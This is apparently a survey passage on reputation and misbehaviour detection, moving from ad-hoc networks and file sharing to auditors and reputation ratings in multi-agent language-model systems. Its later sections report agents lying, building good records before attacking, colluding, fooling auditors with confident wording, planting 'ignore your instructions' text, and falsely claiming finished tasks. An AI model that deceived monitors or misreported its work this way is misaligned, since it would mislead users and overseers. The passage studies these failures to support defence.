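In 2005, Kurkowski, Camp and Colagrosso, in *MANET Simulation Studies*, reviewed all 151 full papers from the first six years of MobiHoc, a leading conference on ad-hoc networks. The CONFIDANT paper appeared there in 2002. Of the 151 papers, 114 relied on simulation, and many left out details that another researcher would need to repeat the work:

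| What the paper stated | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Which simulator it used | 80 of 114 |
| Which version of a public simulator it used | 7 of 58 |
| Whether others could obtain the code | 0 of 114 |
| The radio range of the nodes | 62 of 109 |
| The number of simulation runs | 39 of 109 |
| How it dealt with distortion at the start of a run | 8 of 114 |
| Confidence intervals on its plots | 14 of 112 |

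Kurkowski and colleagues conclude that fewer than 15% of the papers they surveyed were repeatable. The survey is based on what researchers reported, so some of the studies may have been sound, but readers cannot tell which.

Routing tables and queues are empty at the start of a run, which affects the results. The eight papers that dealt with this discarded the first 50 to 1,000 seconds of data, which the survey considers unreliable because the cut-off is arbitrary. Marti and colleagues tested the watchdog in runs of only 200 seconds.

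The size of the simulated area also affects what a simulation tests. According to Kurkowski and colleagues, a scenario with an average of fewer than two hops tests communication between neighbours, not routing. Buchegger and Le Boudec used a one-kilometre square and a radio range of 250 metres, so two randomly placed nodes are at least 2.6 hops apart on average. With the same range, this minimum would be about 1.9 in a 670-metre square like that of Marti and colleagues.

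Of the 38 papers that specified a movement model, 25 used the random waypoint model, in which each node moves in a straight line to a random destination and then picks another. Four used roads or grids, and only two modelled group movement. Random movement favours reputation systems based on first-hand evidence, because it eventually brings every pair of nodes together. People who travel in groups may rarely meet members of other groups, so their devices would depend more on reports from other devices.

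Simulations of reputation systems typically also chose the misbehaving nodes at random, but real faults can be related. A software bug can affect every device running the same version at once, and heavy interference can make all the nodes in an area look as if they are dropping packets. Simulated radios are also usually simpler than real ones, with a fixed range and no walls in the way. This matters because the watchdog's errors depend on what one node can hear of another.

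More simulation runs would not solve these problems. In *A Deployment-First Methodology to Mechanism Design and Refinement in Distributed Systems*, de Vos, Ishmaev and colleagues (2023) describe a simulation as a model of an application running in a model of its environment. A simulation can measure the effect of failures the researcher has thought of, but in their view it cannot reveal new kinds of failure.

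### A watchdog on four laptops

Buchegger, Tissières and Le Boudec (2003), in *A Test-Bed for Misbehavior Detection in Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, tested a watchdog on real radios. They installed DSR on four laptops with ordinary wireless cards and arranged the laptops in a row so that packets needed several hops.

The watchdog relies on A being able to listen to B, and making this possible took some work. The researchers needed a modified driver to put the cards in promiscuous mode. Linux then discarded the overheard packets before the watchdog could inspect them, so they modified that part of the system too. Many versions of Linux also sometimes set a packet's identification number to zero for security reasons, and the watchdog needed this number to match a forwarded packet with its stored copy. Buchegger and colleagues suggest generating a random number in such cases or comparing the packets'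 contents instead.

They then programmed laptops to misbehave. One attacker dropped every tenth packet, and dropped it again whenever the previous node resent it. Others changed the route in a packet's header, removed themselves from route replies to avoid relaying packets, or sent false route errors that made the source abandon a working route. The watchdog detected the attacks in all the experiments. It was weakest against fabricated messages, because a node that isn't named in a false route error usually can't tell that the error is false.

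A always heard B forward a packet within 10 milliseconds, even under heavy traffic. The 100-millisecond limit was therefore generous, and the two seconds that TEDS allows would have been far longer than this small network needed.

Buchegger and colleagues never observed a collision, and they present this as evidence against the concern that collisions would mislead the watchdog. Four laptops in a row are a weak test, because collisions are most common when several streams of traffic cross and nodes transmit without hearing one another. The test software could also block a link between two laptops that were within range. If the researchers created some of the hops this way, the radios could still hear one another and take turns transmitting.

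The paper gives no rate of false accusations, so it cannot confirm or correct the high rate in the 2000 simulation. It does confirm one cause, which is that the watchdog could not distinguish a node that dropped a packet from one that had just moved out of range. Buchegger and colleagues suggest checking whether the watchdog later hears the suspected node send a packet of its own, because that node is then probably still in range. Without this clue, the threshold for misbehaviour has to allow for movement. The experiment shows that ordinary hardware can detect several attacks, but not how many honest nodes a watchdog would accuse in a large network of moving nodes.

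### Uploading to those who upload to you

File sharing offers better evidence, because millions of people have used it. In the original KaZaA, each user's own program announced the user's reputation to others. *BarterCast* (Meulpolder, Pouwelse and colleagues, 2008) reports that a modified program, Kazaa Light, announced a very high reputation by default, which undermined the system for everyone.

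BitTorrent needs no such announcements. To download a file, a user first obtains a torrent, a small description of the file. The torrent contains the address of a tracker, a server that supplies a random selection of the peers in the swarm. It also contains a fingerprint of each block of the file, and a block is typically 64 to 512 kilobytes. A peer can therefore check every block when it arrives, without knowing anything about the sender. The check detects corrupted data, but not a torrent that describes a different file from the one the user wanted.

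Peers decide whom to serve as follows:

1. Every 10 seconds, a peer looks at how fast others have recently sent it data.
2. It uploads to the fastest of them and divides its upload capacity equally among its connections.
3. It also uploads to a few peers chosen at random, usually two in the standard program, and changes them every 30 seconds.

The random uploads give newcomers their first blocks to trade. They also help a peer find faster partners than the ones it has.

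This rule works with first-hand evidence even though two peers rarely meet in more than one swarm. A 700-megabyte file splits into 2,800 blocks of 256 kilobytes, so two peers can trade many times during a single download. The record only has to cover the last few rounds, and a peer that stops uploading soon loses its partners. But the rule gives users no reason to keep sharing a file once they have all of it. Meulpolder and colleagues point out that sharing a completed file even slows the user's other downloads, because it takes up upload capacity that the user could trade for blocks elsewhere.

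### BitTyrant

BitTorrent's success led many researchers to believe that this exchange made it robust against selfish users. Piatek, Isdal and colleagues tested that belief in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?* (2007) by building a selfish client.

They first measured the upload capacities of BitTorrent users, observing 301,595 Internet addresses over 48 hours in April 2006. They used these data to model how fast a peer must upload to another to receive something in return. Above about 14 kilobytes per second, a return was almost certain. In the standard program, a peer with a capacity of *r* kilobytes per second uses about √(0.6*r*) connections. A peer with a capacity of 300 kilobytes per second therefore has about 13 connections and sends about 23 kilobytes per second over each, much more than it needs to send to get a return.

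BitTyrant, their modified client, tries to pay each partner only as much as necessary. For every peer, it estimates *u*, the upload rate needed to get a return, and *d*, the download rate that the peer gives back. It then does the following every 10 seconds:

1. It ranks the peers by *d*/*u*, the amount received per unit of upload.
2. It uploads to them in that order, at rate *u* for each, until its capacity runs out.
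3. If a peer has given a return for three rounds, it lowers *u* for that peer by 10%.
4. If a peer gives no return, it raises *u* by 20%.

Suppose a client can upload 24 kilobytes per second and knows three peers:

| Peer | Upload needed, *u* | Download in return, *d* | *d*/*u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 16 | 2.0 |
| Y | 16 | 24 | 1.5 |
| Z | 15 | 15 | 1.0 |

If a client uploads to each peer at an equal 8 kilobytes per second, only X uploads in return, and the client receives 16 kilobytes per second. BitTyrant uploads to X and Y and receives 40 kilobytes per second for the same total upload.

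Piatek and colleagues tested BitTyrant in 114 real swarms, mostly with 300 to 800 peers. In each swarm, they started BitTyrant and an unmodified copy of Azureus, the most popular client, at the same time and limited both to uploads of 128 kilobytes per second. In the median case, BitTyrant was 1.72 times as fast. It was at least twice as fast in a quarter of the swarms, and in 12 swarms the difference was less than 10%. Some of those 12 had probably just started, so that few peers had data to share.

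They also tested what happens when everyone uses BitTyrant, with 350 computers on PlanetLab, a research network. Downloads became faster as long as peers continued to offer all their capacity, because fast peers put theirs to use sooner. But when fast peers uploaded no more than 100 kilobytes per second, the point beyond which uploading more hardly sped up their own downloads, slow peers took an average of 733 seconds to download. A single BitTyrant client of the same speed took 314 seconds in a swarm whose fast peers had no such limit.

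Much of BitTorrent's speed therefore came from fast peers that gave more than they had to. Piatek and colleagues conclude that the network worked well mainly because most people used their software as it came. In *Unveiling BitTyrant*, Carra, Neglia and Michiardi dispute that BitTyrant's advantage came from its careful division of upload capacity. They attribute it to the larger number of connections the client opens, and even found BitTyrant altruistic in some respects. The cause matters for the remedy, since limiting connections is simpler than adding a new rule of exchange, but it doesn't change the finding that a modified client could download much faster.

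The thesis *Sharing Incentives for Lazy Free-Riders in BitTorrent and the BarterCast Reputation System* distinguishes "die-hard" free riders, who subvert the protocol, from "lazy" ones, who follow it but are reluctant to share. It reports that people often observed lazy free riders in BitTorrent but seldom die-hard ones. Many users will close a program when their download finishes, but few will modify it to save bandwidth, which may explain why BitTorrent kept working despite a known weakness.

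### BarterCast

Some private BitTorrent communities used a central record to solve the problem of users who leave early. Their trackers store how much each user has uploaded and downloaded and ban users who share too little, usually after giving newcomers a month to build up a balance. To get the same effect without a central tracker, Meulpolder and colleagues designed BarterCast for Tribler, a file-sharing program that researchers at Delft University of Technology develop and use for experiments.

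BarterCast peers share records of transfers rather than opinions. Each peer counts how much data it has exchanged with every other peer. It regularly sends the peers it knows its counts for the peers that have uploaded the most to it, up to a maximum of ten. Like a node in Buchegger and Le Boudec's system, it does not pass on what it has heard from others.

From its own counts and these reports, peer A draws a map of who has sent data to whom. To rate B, it calculates two maximum flows: *in*, the flow from B to A, and *out*, the flow from A to B. B's rating is

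R = (2/π) × arctan(γ(*in* − *out*))

where γ sets how quickly the rating responds to the balance. R is between −1 and 1. The curve is steep near zero and flattens further out, so a first contribution of 100 megabytes makes more difference than another 100 after a gigabyte. A newcomer has a rating of 0. Peers refuse to upload to anyone whose rating is below a threshold, and the threshold is negative so that newcomers can take part. Among the peers above the threshold, BitTorrent's usual rule still decides who gets the data.

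The maximum flow limits what B can gain by lying. If B claims to have sent A 1,000 units, A ignores the claim because it has its own count of what B sent. In another of the paper's examples, B claims to have sent 1,000 units to its accomplice C, which claims to have sent 1,000 to D. A has received only 15 units from D, so it credits B with at most 15. The true figure was 5, so the lie helps B a little, but B can never gain more than D has earned from A.

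B can also lie by omission, and BarterCast has less protection against this. A peer reports on those that uploaded the most to it, so a free rider that uploads nothing will rarely appear in the reports of the peers it took data from. Its debts are reported mainly in its own messages, and a modified client could omit them. BarterCast therefore works better against lazy free riders, whose software reports honestly, than against die-hard ones. A free rider can also whitewash its record by taking a new identity, which starts at 0.

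Meulpolder and colleagues used records of user behaviour from a private tracker to simulate 100 peers in ten swarms for one week. Sharers continued to upload for 10 hours after each download, while free riders left immediately. At first the free riders downloaded faster, because they could use all their upload capacity for trading. By the end of the week, their speed had fallen to about half that of the sharers. Stricter settings widened the gap but also slowed the sharers, because they lost the blocks that free riders would have traded. The researchers hoped that free riders would respond by sharing more, but the simulated users could not change their habits. The tests also included no peers that lied.

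The available evidence from the deployed system is more about coverage than behaviour. Tribler's *Pirates and Samaritans* shows a map of 690 peers that one ordinary peer had built within six weeks of BarterCast's release. That peer had traded directly with only 52 of them. Its information about the rest came from reports, and the paper warns that all of it could be fraudulent.

*A Robust Distributed Reputation Mechanism for Peer-to-Peer Systems* (Delaviz Aghbolagh, 2013) addresses three weaknesses of the deployed system: the accuracy of its ratings, its security, and the resources needed to spread and store so many records. Its proposals include letting peers pass on reports they had received from others, calculating flows over longer paths, and using a protocol against Sybil attacks. Each addresses a problem that grows when peers know most of the network only through others' reports.

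Tribler later switched to storing its records in TrustChain, a ledger in which both parties sign a record of each transfer. A peer therefore cannot falsely claim to have uploaded data to an honest peer, but two accomplices can still sign a false record. Users share these records, calculate ratings from them and use the ratings to decide whom to serve.

de Vos and colleagues released TrustChain to Tribler's users after testing it on their own computers, and found failures that the tests had missed. A user could record only one transaction at a time, although Tribler constantly deals with several peers at once, so the researchers had to redesign the records. They could not choose a sensible interval for sharing records until they had data from several releases. On one version of Windows, the database occasionally became corrupted. None of these failures required an attacker. An honest user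 whose records are missing or late can look like a free rider, so such faults can cause false accusations just as collisions do in a wireless network.

### Peer scores in GossipSub

GossipSub spreads messages through large peer-to-peer networks, including those of the blockchains Ethereum and Filecoin. Members of these blockchain networks must pass on new transactions and blocks quickly, and attackers may try to delay or prevent their delivery. For each topic, a member sends complete messages to a small set of neighbours, called its mesh, and tells some other peers only which messages it has. Those peers can request any they missed.

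Each member scores the peers it is connected to. The score is a weighted sum:

| What A records about B | Effect on B's score |
|---|---|
| Time spent in A's mesh | Bonus, up to a limit |
| Messages that B was the first to deliver | Bonus, up to a limit |
| Shortfall from the expected number of deliveries in the mesh | Penalty that grows with the square of the shortfall |
| Invalid messages | Penalty that grows with the square of their number |
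| Too many peers at B's Internet address | Penalty that grows with the square of the excess |
| Breaches of the protocol, such as offering messages and not sending them | Penalty that grows with the square of the count |
| A value supplied by the application | Bonus or penalty |

A can measure deliveries because several neighbours send it the same messages. If B fails to deliver one that others did, A notices without overhearing B's traffic to anyone else. The address penalty makes it harder to run many false identities, though it can also penalise honest users who share an address.

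The counters decay at regular intervals, much like the counts in a Beta rating. But GossipSub adds its counters up instead of taking a ratio, so an old penalty shrinks towards zero even if A observes nothing new, and a peer can recover. Delivery counts decay too, so a peer in the mesh has to keep delivering. A keeps B's score for a while after B disconnects, so B can't clear a penalty by reconnecting under the same identity.

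If a peer's score is negative, A removes it from its mesh. At successively lower thresholds, A stops exchanging lists of messages with the peer, then stops sending it A's own new messages, and finally ignores everything the peer sends. Members never share the scores they give their peers.

Vyzovitis and colleagues (2020) tested the GossipSub protocol with more than 5,000 virtual nodes on Amazon's cloud service. In one version of an on-off attack, many false identities behaved well until they had good scores, then all stopped forwarding messages at once. The researchers concluded that the protocol withstood the attacks they tried. The tests ran the real software, but the researchers chose the attackers' strategies.

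In *Formal Model-Driven Analysis of Resilience of GossipSub to Attacks from Misbehaving Peers*, Kumar, von Hippel and colleagues (2022) modelled the protocol mathematically in a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs, to examine systematically whether the score always penalises bad behaviour. Whether it does depends on the weights and limits that each application chooses. Filecoin's settings had all the properties they tested. With Ethereum's settings at the time, they could construct attacks on a network of any size in which peers never forwarded a topic's messages but kept positive scores, so no neighbour removed them. This is possible because the score is a weighted sum, so credit for one kind of behaviour can outweigh a small penalty for another.

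### When first-hand evidence is enough

BitTorrent's exchange and GossipSub's scores can both do without second-hand evidence because they are designed so that the same peers deal with one another repeatedly. BitTorrent divides a file into thousands of blocks, and GossipSub maintains connections over which messages flow continuously. Slow detection, which made reports attractive in mobile ad-hoc networks, is therefore less of a problem. False reports also cannot affect local scores, so these systems do not depend on how much lying a deviation test can withstand.

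BarterCast needed reports because it aimed to reward users for what they did in other swarms, for peers they would never meet again. The private trackers had the same aim and achieved it with a central record. Tribler had about 40,000 monthly users when de Vos and colleagues wrote in 2023. It continued to use second-hand evidence but replaced unsigned claims with records that both parties sign.

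## Watchdogs among language-model agents

In a multi-agent language-model system, several agents work on the same task, often in different roles, such as solving a problem, writing code or checking the result. Each agent's output becomes part of other agents' input, so one misleading message can spoil the final answer.

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats coordination among agents as an ad-hoc networking problem. Its system, RAPS, has no central agent that assigns work. Each agent chooses which others receive its messages and uses a rating system to avoid unreliable ones. The rating system closely follows Buchegger and Le Boudec's.

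### From packets to messages

The two kinds of system correspond as follows:

| Ad-hoc network | RAPS |
|---|---|
| Node | Agent |
| Packet | Message in ordinary language |
| Overhearing the next node | A language model that reads and judges the next agent's output |
| Dropping or altering a packet | Factual errors, misuse of tools and similar faults |

Routing differs more, because a packet in DSR has a fixed destination, whereas a message in RAPS goes to the agents best suited to work on it next. Each agent has a description of its role, such as "Python expert", which it can rewrite as the task develops. A broker compares each new message with these descriptions and selects up to three agents that match.

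One of the paper's examples is a word problem. A man drives away from home for three hours at 60 miles per hour and then turns back. Over the next four hours, he spends two in standstill traffic, half an hour driving at 30 miles per hour and the rest at 80. How far from home is he then? Agent A calculates that he drove 180 miles out and passes the problem to B and C to work out the return distance. C finds the correct figure, 135 miles, which leaves the man 45 miles from home. B, which is instructed to lie, assumes that the standstill traffic moves at 5 miles per hour.

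RAPS is designed to handle B's message as follows:

1. A's watchdog, a language model that acts as an auditor, reads B's output together with A's own role and history. It records 1 if it finds misbehaviour and 0 if the output is useful and consistent. Here it should record 1.
2. A updates its Beta rating of B with a fading factor of 0.9. If B was a stranger, its counts change from (1, 1) to (1.9, 0.9), and its estimated failure rate rises from 0.5 to 0.68.
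3. A can ask a few witnesses, which are agents that have recently dealt with B, for their first-hand counts.
4. A applies a deviation test to each report and uses the result to update its trust rating of the witness.
5. A multiplies the counts in the reports it accepts by a weight ω, which is less than 1, and adds them to its rating of B.
6. When A next chooses recipients, its broker leaves out B if B's estimated failure rate is 0.7 or higher.

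When A uses only first-hand evidence, it excludes a stranger after two bad verdicts in a row. It excludes an agent with a long good record only after twelve bad messages in a row.

### A deviation test that takes certainty into account

The original deviation test looks only at the difference between the reported failure rate and the receiver's estimate. RAPS divides this difference by a measure of how uncertain the two figures are:

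score = |reported rate − own estimate| / √(variance of the report + variance of the own rating)

A report fails if its score is at least δ. Suppose A's rating of B is (2, 8), an estimated failure rate of 0.2:

| Report on B | Reported failure rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| (600, 400) | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| (9, 1) | 0.9 | 4.6 |

With δ = 3, A would accept only the first report, whereas the original test would also accept the second. In RAPS, inventing hundreds of observations makes a liar's report easier to reject.

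The new test still gives strangers little protection. If A has no evidence about B, A's rating of B is so uncertain that no report about B can score above about 1.73. A tolerance of 3 would therefore let through every lie about a stranger.

Like the original, the new test can reject an honest report from the first witness to a change in behaviour. If A has seen B behave well 20 times and a new witness then sees B fail ten times in a row, the witness's report scores about 11, so A accepts the report only if A already trusts the witness.

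The rule for trusted witnesses appears to be reversed. RAPS records a failed deviation test as 1, so a witness whose reports often fail gets a high trust rating. Yet the main text counts a witness as trusted if the mean of this rating is *at or above* a threshold, which would admit the least reliable witnesses. The appendix applies the opposite rule to the reputation rating, accepting only agents with a mean below 0.7. Low values are almost certainly meant to be good for both ratings, as in Buchegger and Le Boudec's system.

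It is also unclear whether the experiments used witnesses. The pseudocode has no step for collecting reports, and the list of settings gives no values for δ, ω or the trust threshold.

### What the attack test measured

Li and colleagues tested RAPS on 153 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many school and university subjects. They turned some agents into adversaries by replacing their role descriptions with that of a liar. The percentages of correct answers were as follows:

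| Honest agents | Adversaries | With reputation | Without reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 88.2 | 86.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 87.6 | 83.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 84.3 | 69.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 83.0 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 86.3 | 53.6 |

With one adversary, the difference is only six questions and could be due to chance. With three adversaries among five agents, it is 76 questions, far too many for chance to explain. Reputation kept the adversaries from ruining the result, but the group lost the benefit of working together. The protected group scored 83.0%, the same as a single honest agent that reasoned step by step in the paper's main comparison.

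The ratings may account for only part of the improvement. The pseudocode resets them for each question, and the experiments allowed at most five rounds of messages. A must judge B twice before excluding it, so the ratings have little time to take effect. The appendix mentions carrying ratings over between sessions only as a possible extension.

The driving example suggests another explanation, that checking each message may help even without a record of past behaviour. B's wrong calculation doesn't reach the agent that writes the final answer, although one bad verdict is not enough to exclude a stranger. Presumably the system discarded the message itself because the auditor found an error in it. The version "without reputation" lacks both the auditor and the ratings, so the test can't separate their effects. A version that audits messages but keeps no ratings would show the difference.

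The adversaries were also simple. They had instructions to lie throughout, so none built up a good record first or adapted to the auditor, as some attackers do in the tests in *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues also didn't test witnesses that lie about other agents, which the deviation test is meant to guard against. They acknowledge that adversaries can do harm before the watchdogs have gathered enough evidence.

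The paper does not report how often the auditor was wrong or how much overhead it added. The agents, the auditors and the component that rewrites role descriptions all use the same commercial language model. In the pseudocode, a message typically requires one call to update the agent's role, one to write the message and one to judge it, so auditing increases the number of calls by about half. Witness reports would add little overhead, because witnesses only send stored counts.

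### Three other ways to rate agents

Three designs from 2025 also rate agents by the quality of their output: credibility scoring, by Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*; Feng and Pan's *SentinelNet* (2025); and a reputation filter by Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DRF*. They differ in who judges and in what happens to an agent with a poor rating:

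| Design | Who judges | Effect of a poor rating |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility scoring | One outside model | The agent's answers count for less |
| SentinelNet | A small trained model in each protected agent | The protected agent ignores the sender for the rest of the debate |
| DRF | The other agents | The system is less likely to choose the agent again |

**Credibility scoring** starts every agent at 0.5. After each question, the judge gives the team's answer a reward *r* between −1 and 1 and estimates each agent's contribution *c*. An agent's score *C* then changes to

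*C* × (1 + η*cr*)

where η is the learning rate. Under this formula, a wrong answer penalises every agent that contributed to it, even an honest one. The paper's worked examples follow a fairer rule that compares each agent's contribution with the team average. After a wrong answer, agents that contributed more than average lose credibility and those that contributed less gain some. The numbers fit a learning rate of 0.1, so an agent that contributes twice the average to a wrong answer loses 2% of its score. It would take about 35 such answers to halve the score.

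Ebrahimi and colleagues tested teams of two honest agents and three adversaries, all running on small open models. A coordinating model combined the agents' answers, with or without access to the agents' scores. With agents based on the model Qwen2.5, using the scores raised accuracy from 65% to 75.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 17.5% to 43% on mathematics and statistics questions from MMLU. But in one arrangement, agents based on Mistral did seven percentage points worse on open-ended research questions when the coordinator used the scores.

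Simple majority voting beat credibility scoring on GSM8K, even though most agents were adversaries. Judging by the message logs, this may be because adversaries sometimes switched to the correct answer during the discussion, either persuaded by honest agents or trying to hide their role. Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that real attackers may be harder to influence than models instructed to behave badly.

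**SentinelNet** judges agents on each round separately instead of building up a rating over time. Feng and Pan trained a 3-billion-parameter model on more than 100,000 pairs of good and bad replies from simulated debates. In each round, a protected agent uses this model to score every reply and permanently ignores the *k* agents with the lowest scores. One bad round is therefore enough to exclude an agent, which leaves no time for an on-off attack but also gives an honest agent no chance to recover from a mistake.

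The rule also requires the designer to guess how many adversaries there are. If *k* is 2 and all agents are honest, each protected agent still ignores at least two of them. If *k* is too small, some adversaries remain after the first round.

Feng and Pan tested the detector in groups of five honest agents and three adversaries, using six kinds of attack. Without an attack, accuracy was 97% or 98%. By the third round, it recovered to between 90% and 94% against the three attacks in the training data, and to between 83% and 88% against the other three. The detector therefore works on unfamiliar attacks, though less well.

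Across six benchmarks, the detector classified 86% to 92% of agents correctly, which is lower than the abstract's description of detection as close to 100% within two rounds. It flagged 8% to 13% of honest agents and missed 9% to 14% of adversaries. In a group with five honest agents, that means about one false accusation in every two debates. The detector added only about 5% to the time for each round because the scoring model is small. If every agent checks every other, the total computation grows with the square of the number of agents.

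Feng and Pan argue that adversaries could not easily imitate good replies or introduce small errors gradually, but they did not test adversaries that try to evade the detector.

In **DRF**, agents grade one another's solutions. A solution's score is the average of these grades, weighted by e^*r*, where *r* is the grader's reputation. Reputations run from 0 to 1, so a grader with the highest possible reputation counts only about 2.7 times as much as one with the lowest. A few liars with poor reputations could still outweigh an honest grader. Like EigenTrust, DRF uses one number for both the quality of an agent's work and the honesty of its grades.

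An agent's reputation starts at 0.5 and rises if its score *w*, here between 0 and 1, reaches a threshold. If the score is too low, the reputation falls by 0.1 × *w* × *r*. As printed, this formula penalizes better work more, and an agent with a score of zero loses nothing. The accompanying text says that lower scores should cause larger falls, so the formula is probably a misprint.

DRF chooses agents by balancing reputation and cost against the need to try agents it has rarely used. According to the paper, an agent whose reputation reaches 0.9 needs no further checks. An agent that scored 0.9 in every round would reach that threshold after 18 rounds and could then misbehave safely, although the pseudocode continues to update the reputation of every selected agent.

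Lou and colleagues tested groups of 6, 12 and 18 agents, all based on the model DeepSeek-R1. They told some agents to produce mostly wrong answers, some to produce mediocre ones and some to do their best. With 18 agents, DRF solved 92.9% of tasks on the programming benchmark HumanEval, compared with 88.3% for DyLAN, an earlier system in which agents also assess one another. On logic puzzles, the figures were 70.5% and 66.2%. These results suggest that DRF can find the more capable agents in a mixed group. They give little evidence about how it handles attacks, because all the graders were told to mark strictly and none were told to lie.

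### What an auditor can see

A radio watchdog can check whether B forwarded a packet unchanged, but not whether the contents are true. In a group of language-model agents, B is supposed to change the message, because its job is to add a calculation or a piece of code. The watchdog has no stored copy to compare with the result, so it has to interpret the content. An auditing model can detect that B wrongly treated "standstill" traffic as moving at 5 miles per hour, or that B used a tool it didn't need.

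Auditing also removes three of the watchdog's six blind spots, because A receives B's complete output and collisions and weak signals no longer matter. False reports, occasional misbehaviour and collusion remain. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that one agent sees only its own part of a conversation, so it can't detect coordinated manipulation. It proposes separate monitoring agents that see the whole exchange.

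A central monitor would be an attractive target for attackers. In Li and colleagues' tests, a rival system with a central controller answered 84.3% of questions correctly without an attack, but only 13.7% when the controller was the adversary. The local watchdogs in RAPS avoid this risk but observe less of the system.

### How an auditor can be wrong

A language-model auditor can misclassify a record even after reading all of it, whereas a radio watchdog errs mainly when it fails to hear something. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) measured an auditor's errors on OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of safe and unsafe agent behaviour. The auditor flagged 81.5% of the unsafe records and 11.8% of the safe ones. If one record in 20 were unsafe, only about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

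The auditor made about eight checks per run and used 47,800 tokens, the units of text providers usually charge for. Simple rules for when to call the auditor, tuned together with its instructions, reduced this to 14,600. False alarms fell to 5.9%, but the auditor then caught only 72.8% of the unsafe records.

Ratings can tolerate such errors if they occur at random, especially once an agent has a long good record. But an auditor's errors often have a lasting cause. The auditor may lack the specialist knowledge to follow a correct argument, or prefer a particular style of writing. It will then misjudge the same agent repeatedly, and further observations will only make the wrong rating look more certain. This is a particular concern in RAPS, where the auditor and the agents run on the same model and may share the same misconceptions.

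*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) identifies one such bias. It studies "false success", in which an agent claims to have finished a task but the records show otherwise. For example, an airline agent may tell a customer that it has issued a refund when the database contains none. In two sets of customer-service tasks, almost half of all failures were false successes.

Advani asked five language models to distinguish false successes from real ones. He measured how often a judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, where guessing would score 50%. No combination of model and instructions scored above 65%, even when the judge had the full task specification. The judges relied on confident closing statements. They rated an agent's record as much more likely to be complete if it contained phrases that claimed success, whether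 or not the agent had succeeded.

In a second benchmark, the judges saw only a list of the agents' actions, without closing statements. They were even worse at telling false successes from failures the agents had admitted, with a best result of 54%. Here they mistook long sequences of actions for progress. The judges included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and newer models may do better.

Simple statistical classifiers scored 83% on the first benchmark and 95% on the second, on tasks they had not seen in training. They learned which words or actions tend to accompany false success. This makes them useful for detecting ordinary failures, but an adversary that knew the warning signs could avoid showing those signs. It could also write confidently to impress a language-model judge, which a node cannot do to a radio watchdog.

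A weak judge can also make an otherwise working rating system fail. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with a much smaller model, Llama 3.2, their best result on GSM8K fell by 54%. The smaller model sometimes returned only two contribution scores for a team of five. On HumanEval, GPT-4o mini often rewarded code that didn't work, even though it had a reference solution and a set of tests. After discussion, the team with credibility scores solved at most 16% of a sample of 50 problems, while a single agent had solved 32% without discussion.

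A stronger judge would make fewer mistakes, but Ebrahimi and colleagues note that it might then be simpler to give it the whole task. Running the code against the tests would often be more reliable than using a judge. Similarly, a query to the airline's database shows whether a refund exists, whatever the agent claims. These checks resemble 2ACK, in which A stops relying on what it can hear of B and waits for confirmation from C. They work only when something other than the agent can verify the result. In Advani's data, false successes made up only 3% of failures in telephone support, where a simulated customer could check whether a repair had worked. He cautions that other differences between the tasks may have contributed.

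## When an agent's good record misleads

Auditors judge messages as they pass between agents. Many systems instead have several agents answer the same question and combine their answers at the end. In multi-agent debate, each agent first answers on its own. The agents may then read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. A fixed rule then produces the group's answer. The simplest rule is a majority vote. Others let a judge model choose, or give more weight to agents that did well on earlier questions.

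*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research that attributes most of the gain from debate to voting and little to the exchange of arguments.

### Three agents against seven

Zhang and colleagues use a mathematics problem to illustrate the risk of weighting votes by past record. Ten agents must find the centre of the circle x² − 6x + y² + 2y = 9. Rewriting the equation as (x − 3)² + (y + 1)² = 19 shows that the centre is (3, −1), and seven agents give this answer. The other three are malicious but have excellent records, and they answer (3, 1). The wrong answer wins if their votes have a greater combined weight than the other seven.

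For this to happen, a malicious agent must on average carry more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times the weight of an honest one. How hard this is depends on how the system turns records into weights. If the weight is the estimated success rate, three attackers rated 0.95 win only if the honest agents average less than 0.41. Steeper formulas make the attack much easier. In MiniRep, the system that Zhang and colleagues propose, the historical weight grows roughly with the sixth power of an agent's estimated correctness. Other things being equal, an agent rated 0.90 then has 2.9 times the weight of one rated 0.75. This helps the group when a single expert disagrees with several weaker agents, but it also gives more influence to an expert that turns malicious.

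### Do classical ratings transfer?

Zhang and colleagues argue that classical reputation systems do not transfer to debate between agents. A file-sharing peer can rate its own download, but the only visible outcome of a debate is the joint answer, so nobody observes what each agent contributed. Classical systems also rely on honest behaviour eventually leading to good outcomes, but agents that pressure others to conform, or claim a consensus that doesn't exist, can lead the group to an answer that looks reasonable but is wrong.

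Some systems do observe individual contributions. The auditors in RAPS read every message, and the judge used by Ebrahimi and colleagues estimates how much each agent contributed to the joint answer. MiniRep itself assumes that everyone can see every proposal.

A debate usually has no easy way to check whether a proposal is correct. A user discovers a corrupted song by playing it, but someone who could easily check the centre of a circle might not need ten agents to find it. An auditor replaces that check with another model's opinion, and Advani's false successes show how easily a confident record can mislead a language-model judge. The argument about reasonable-looking wrong answers is therefore the stronger one, and it also applies to systems that audit each message.

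### How MiniRep works

MiniRep combines an agent's record with an assessment of its current answer:

1. It gives each answer a quality score, *q*, from 0 to 1. The score combines agreement with the other answers and the opinion of a verifier, a small language model that Zhang and colleagues trained to recognise correct answers. The verifier normally has three quarters of the weight.
2. It estimates a risk value, *r*, also from 0 to 1. A second small model looks for signs of an attack, such as text that tells other agents to ignore their instructions or falsely claims that everyone agrees.
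3. It multiplies the agent's historical weight by e^(3(*q* − *q*ₘ) − 8*r*), where *q*ₘ is the median quality of the current answers. Agents that it blocks or has recently found suspicious receive further penalties.
4. It limits the total weight of each clone group, the agents that run on the same underlying model.
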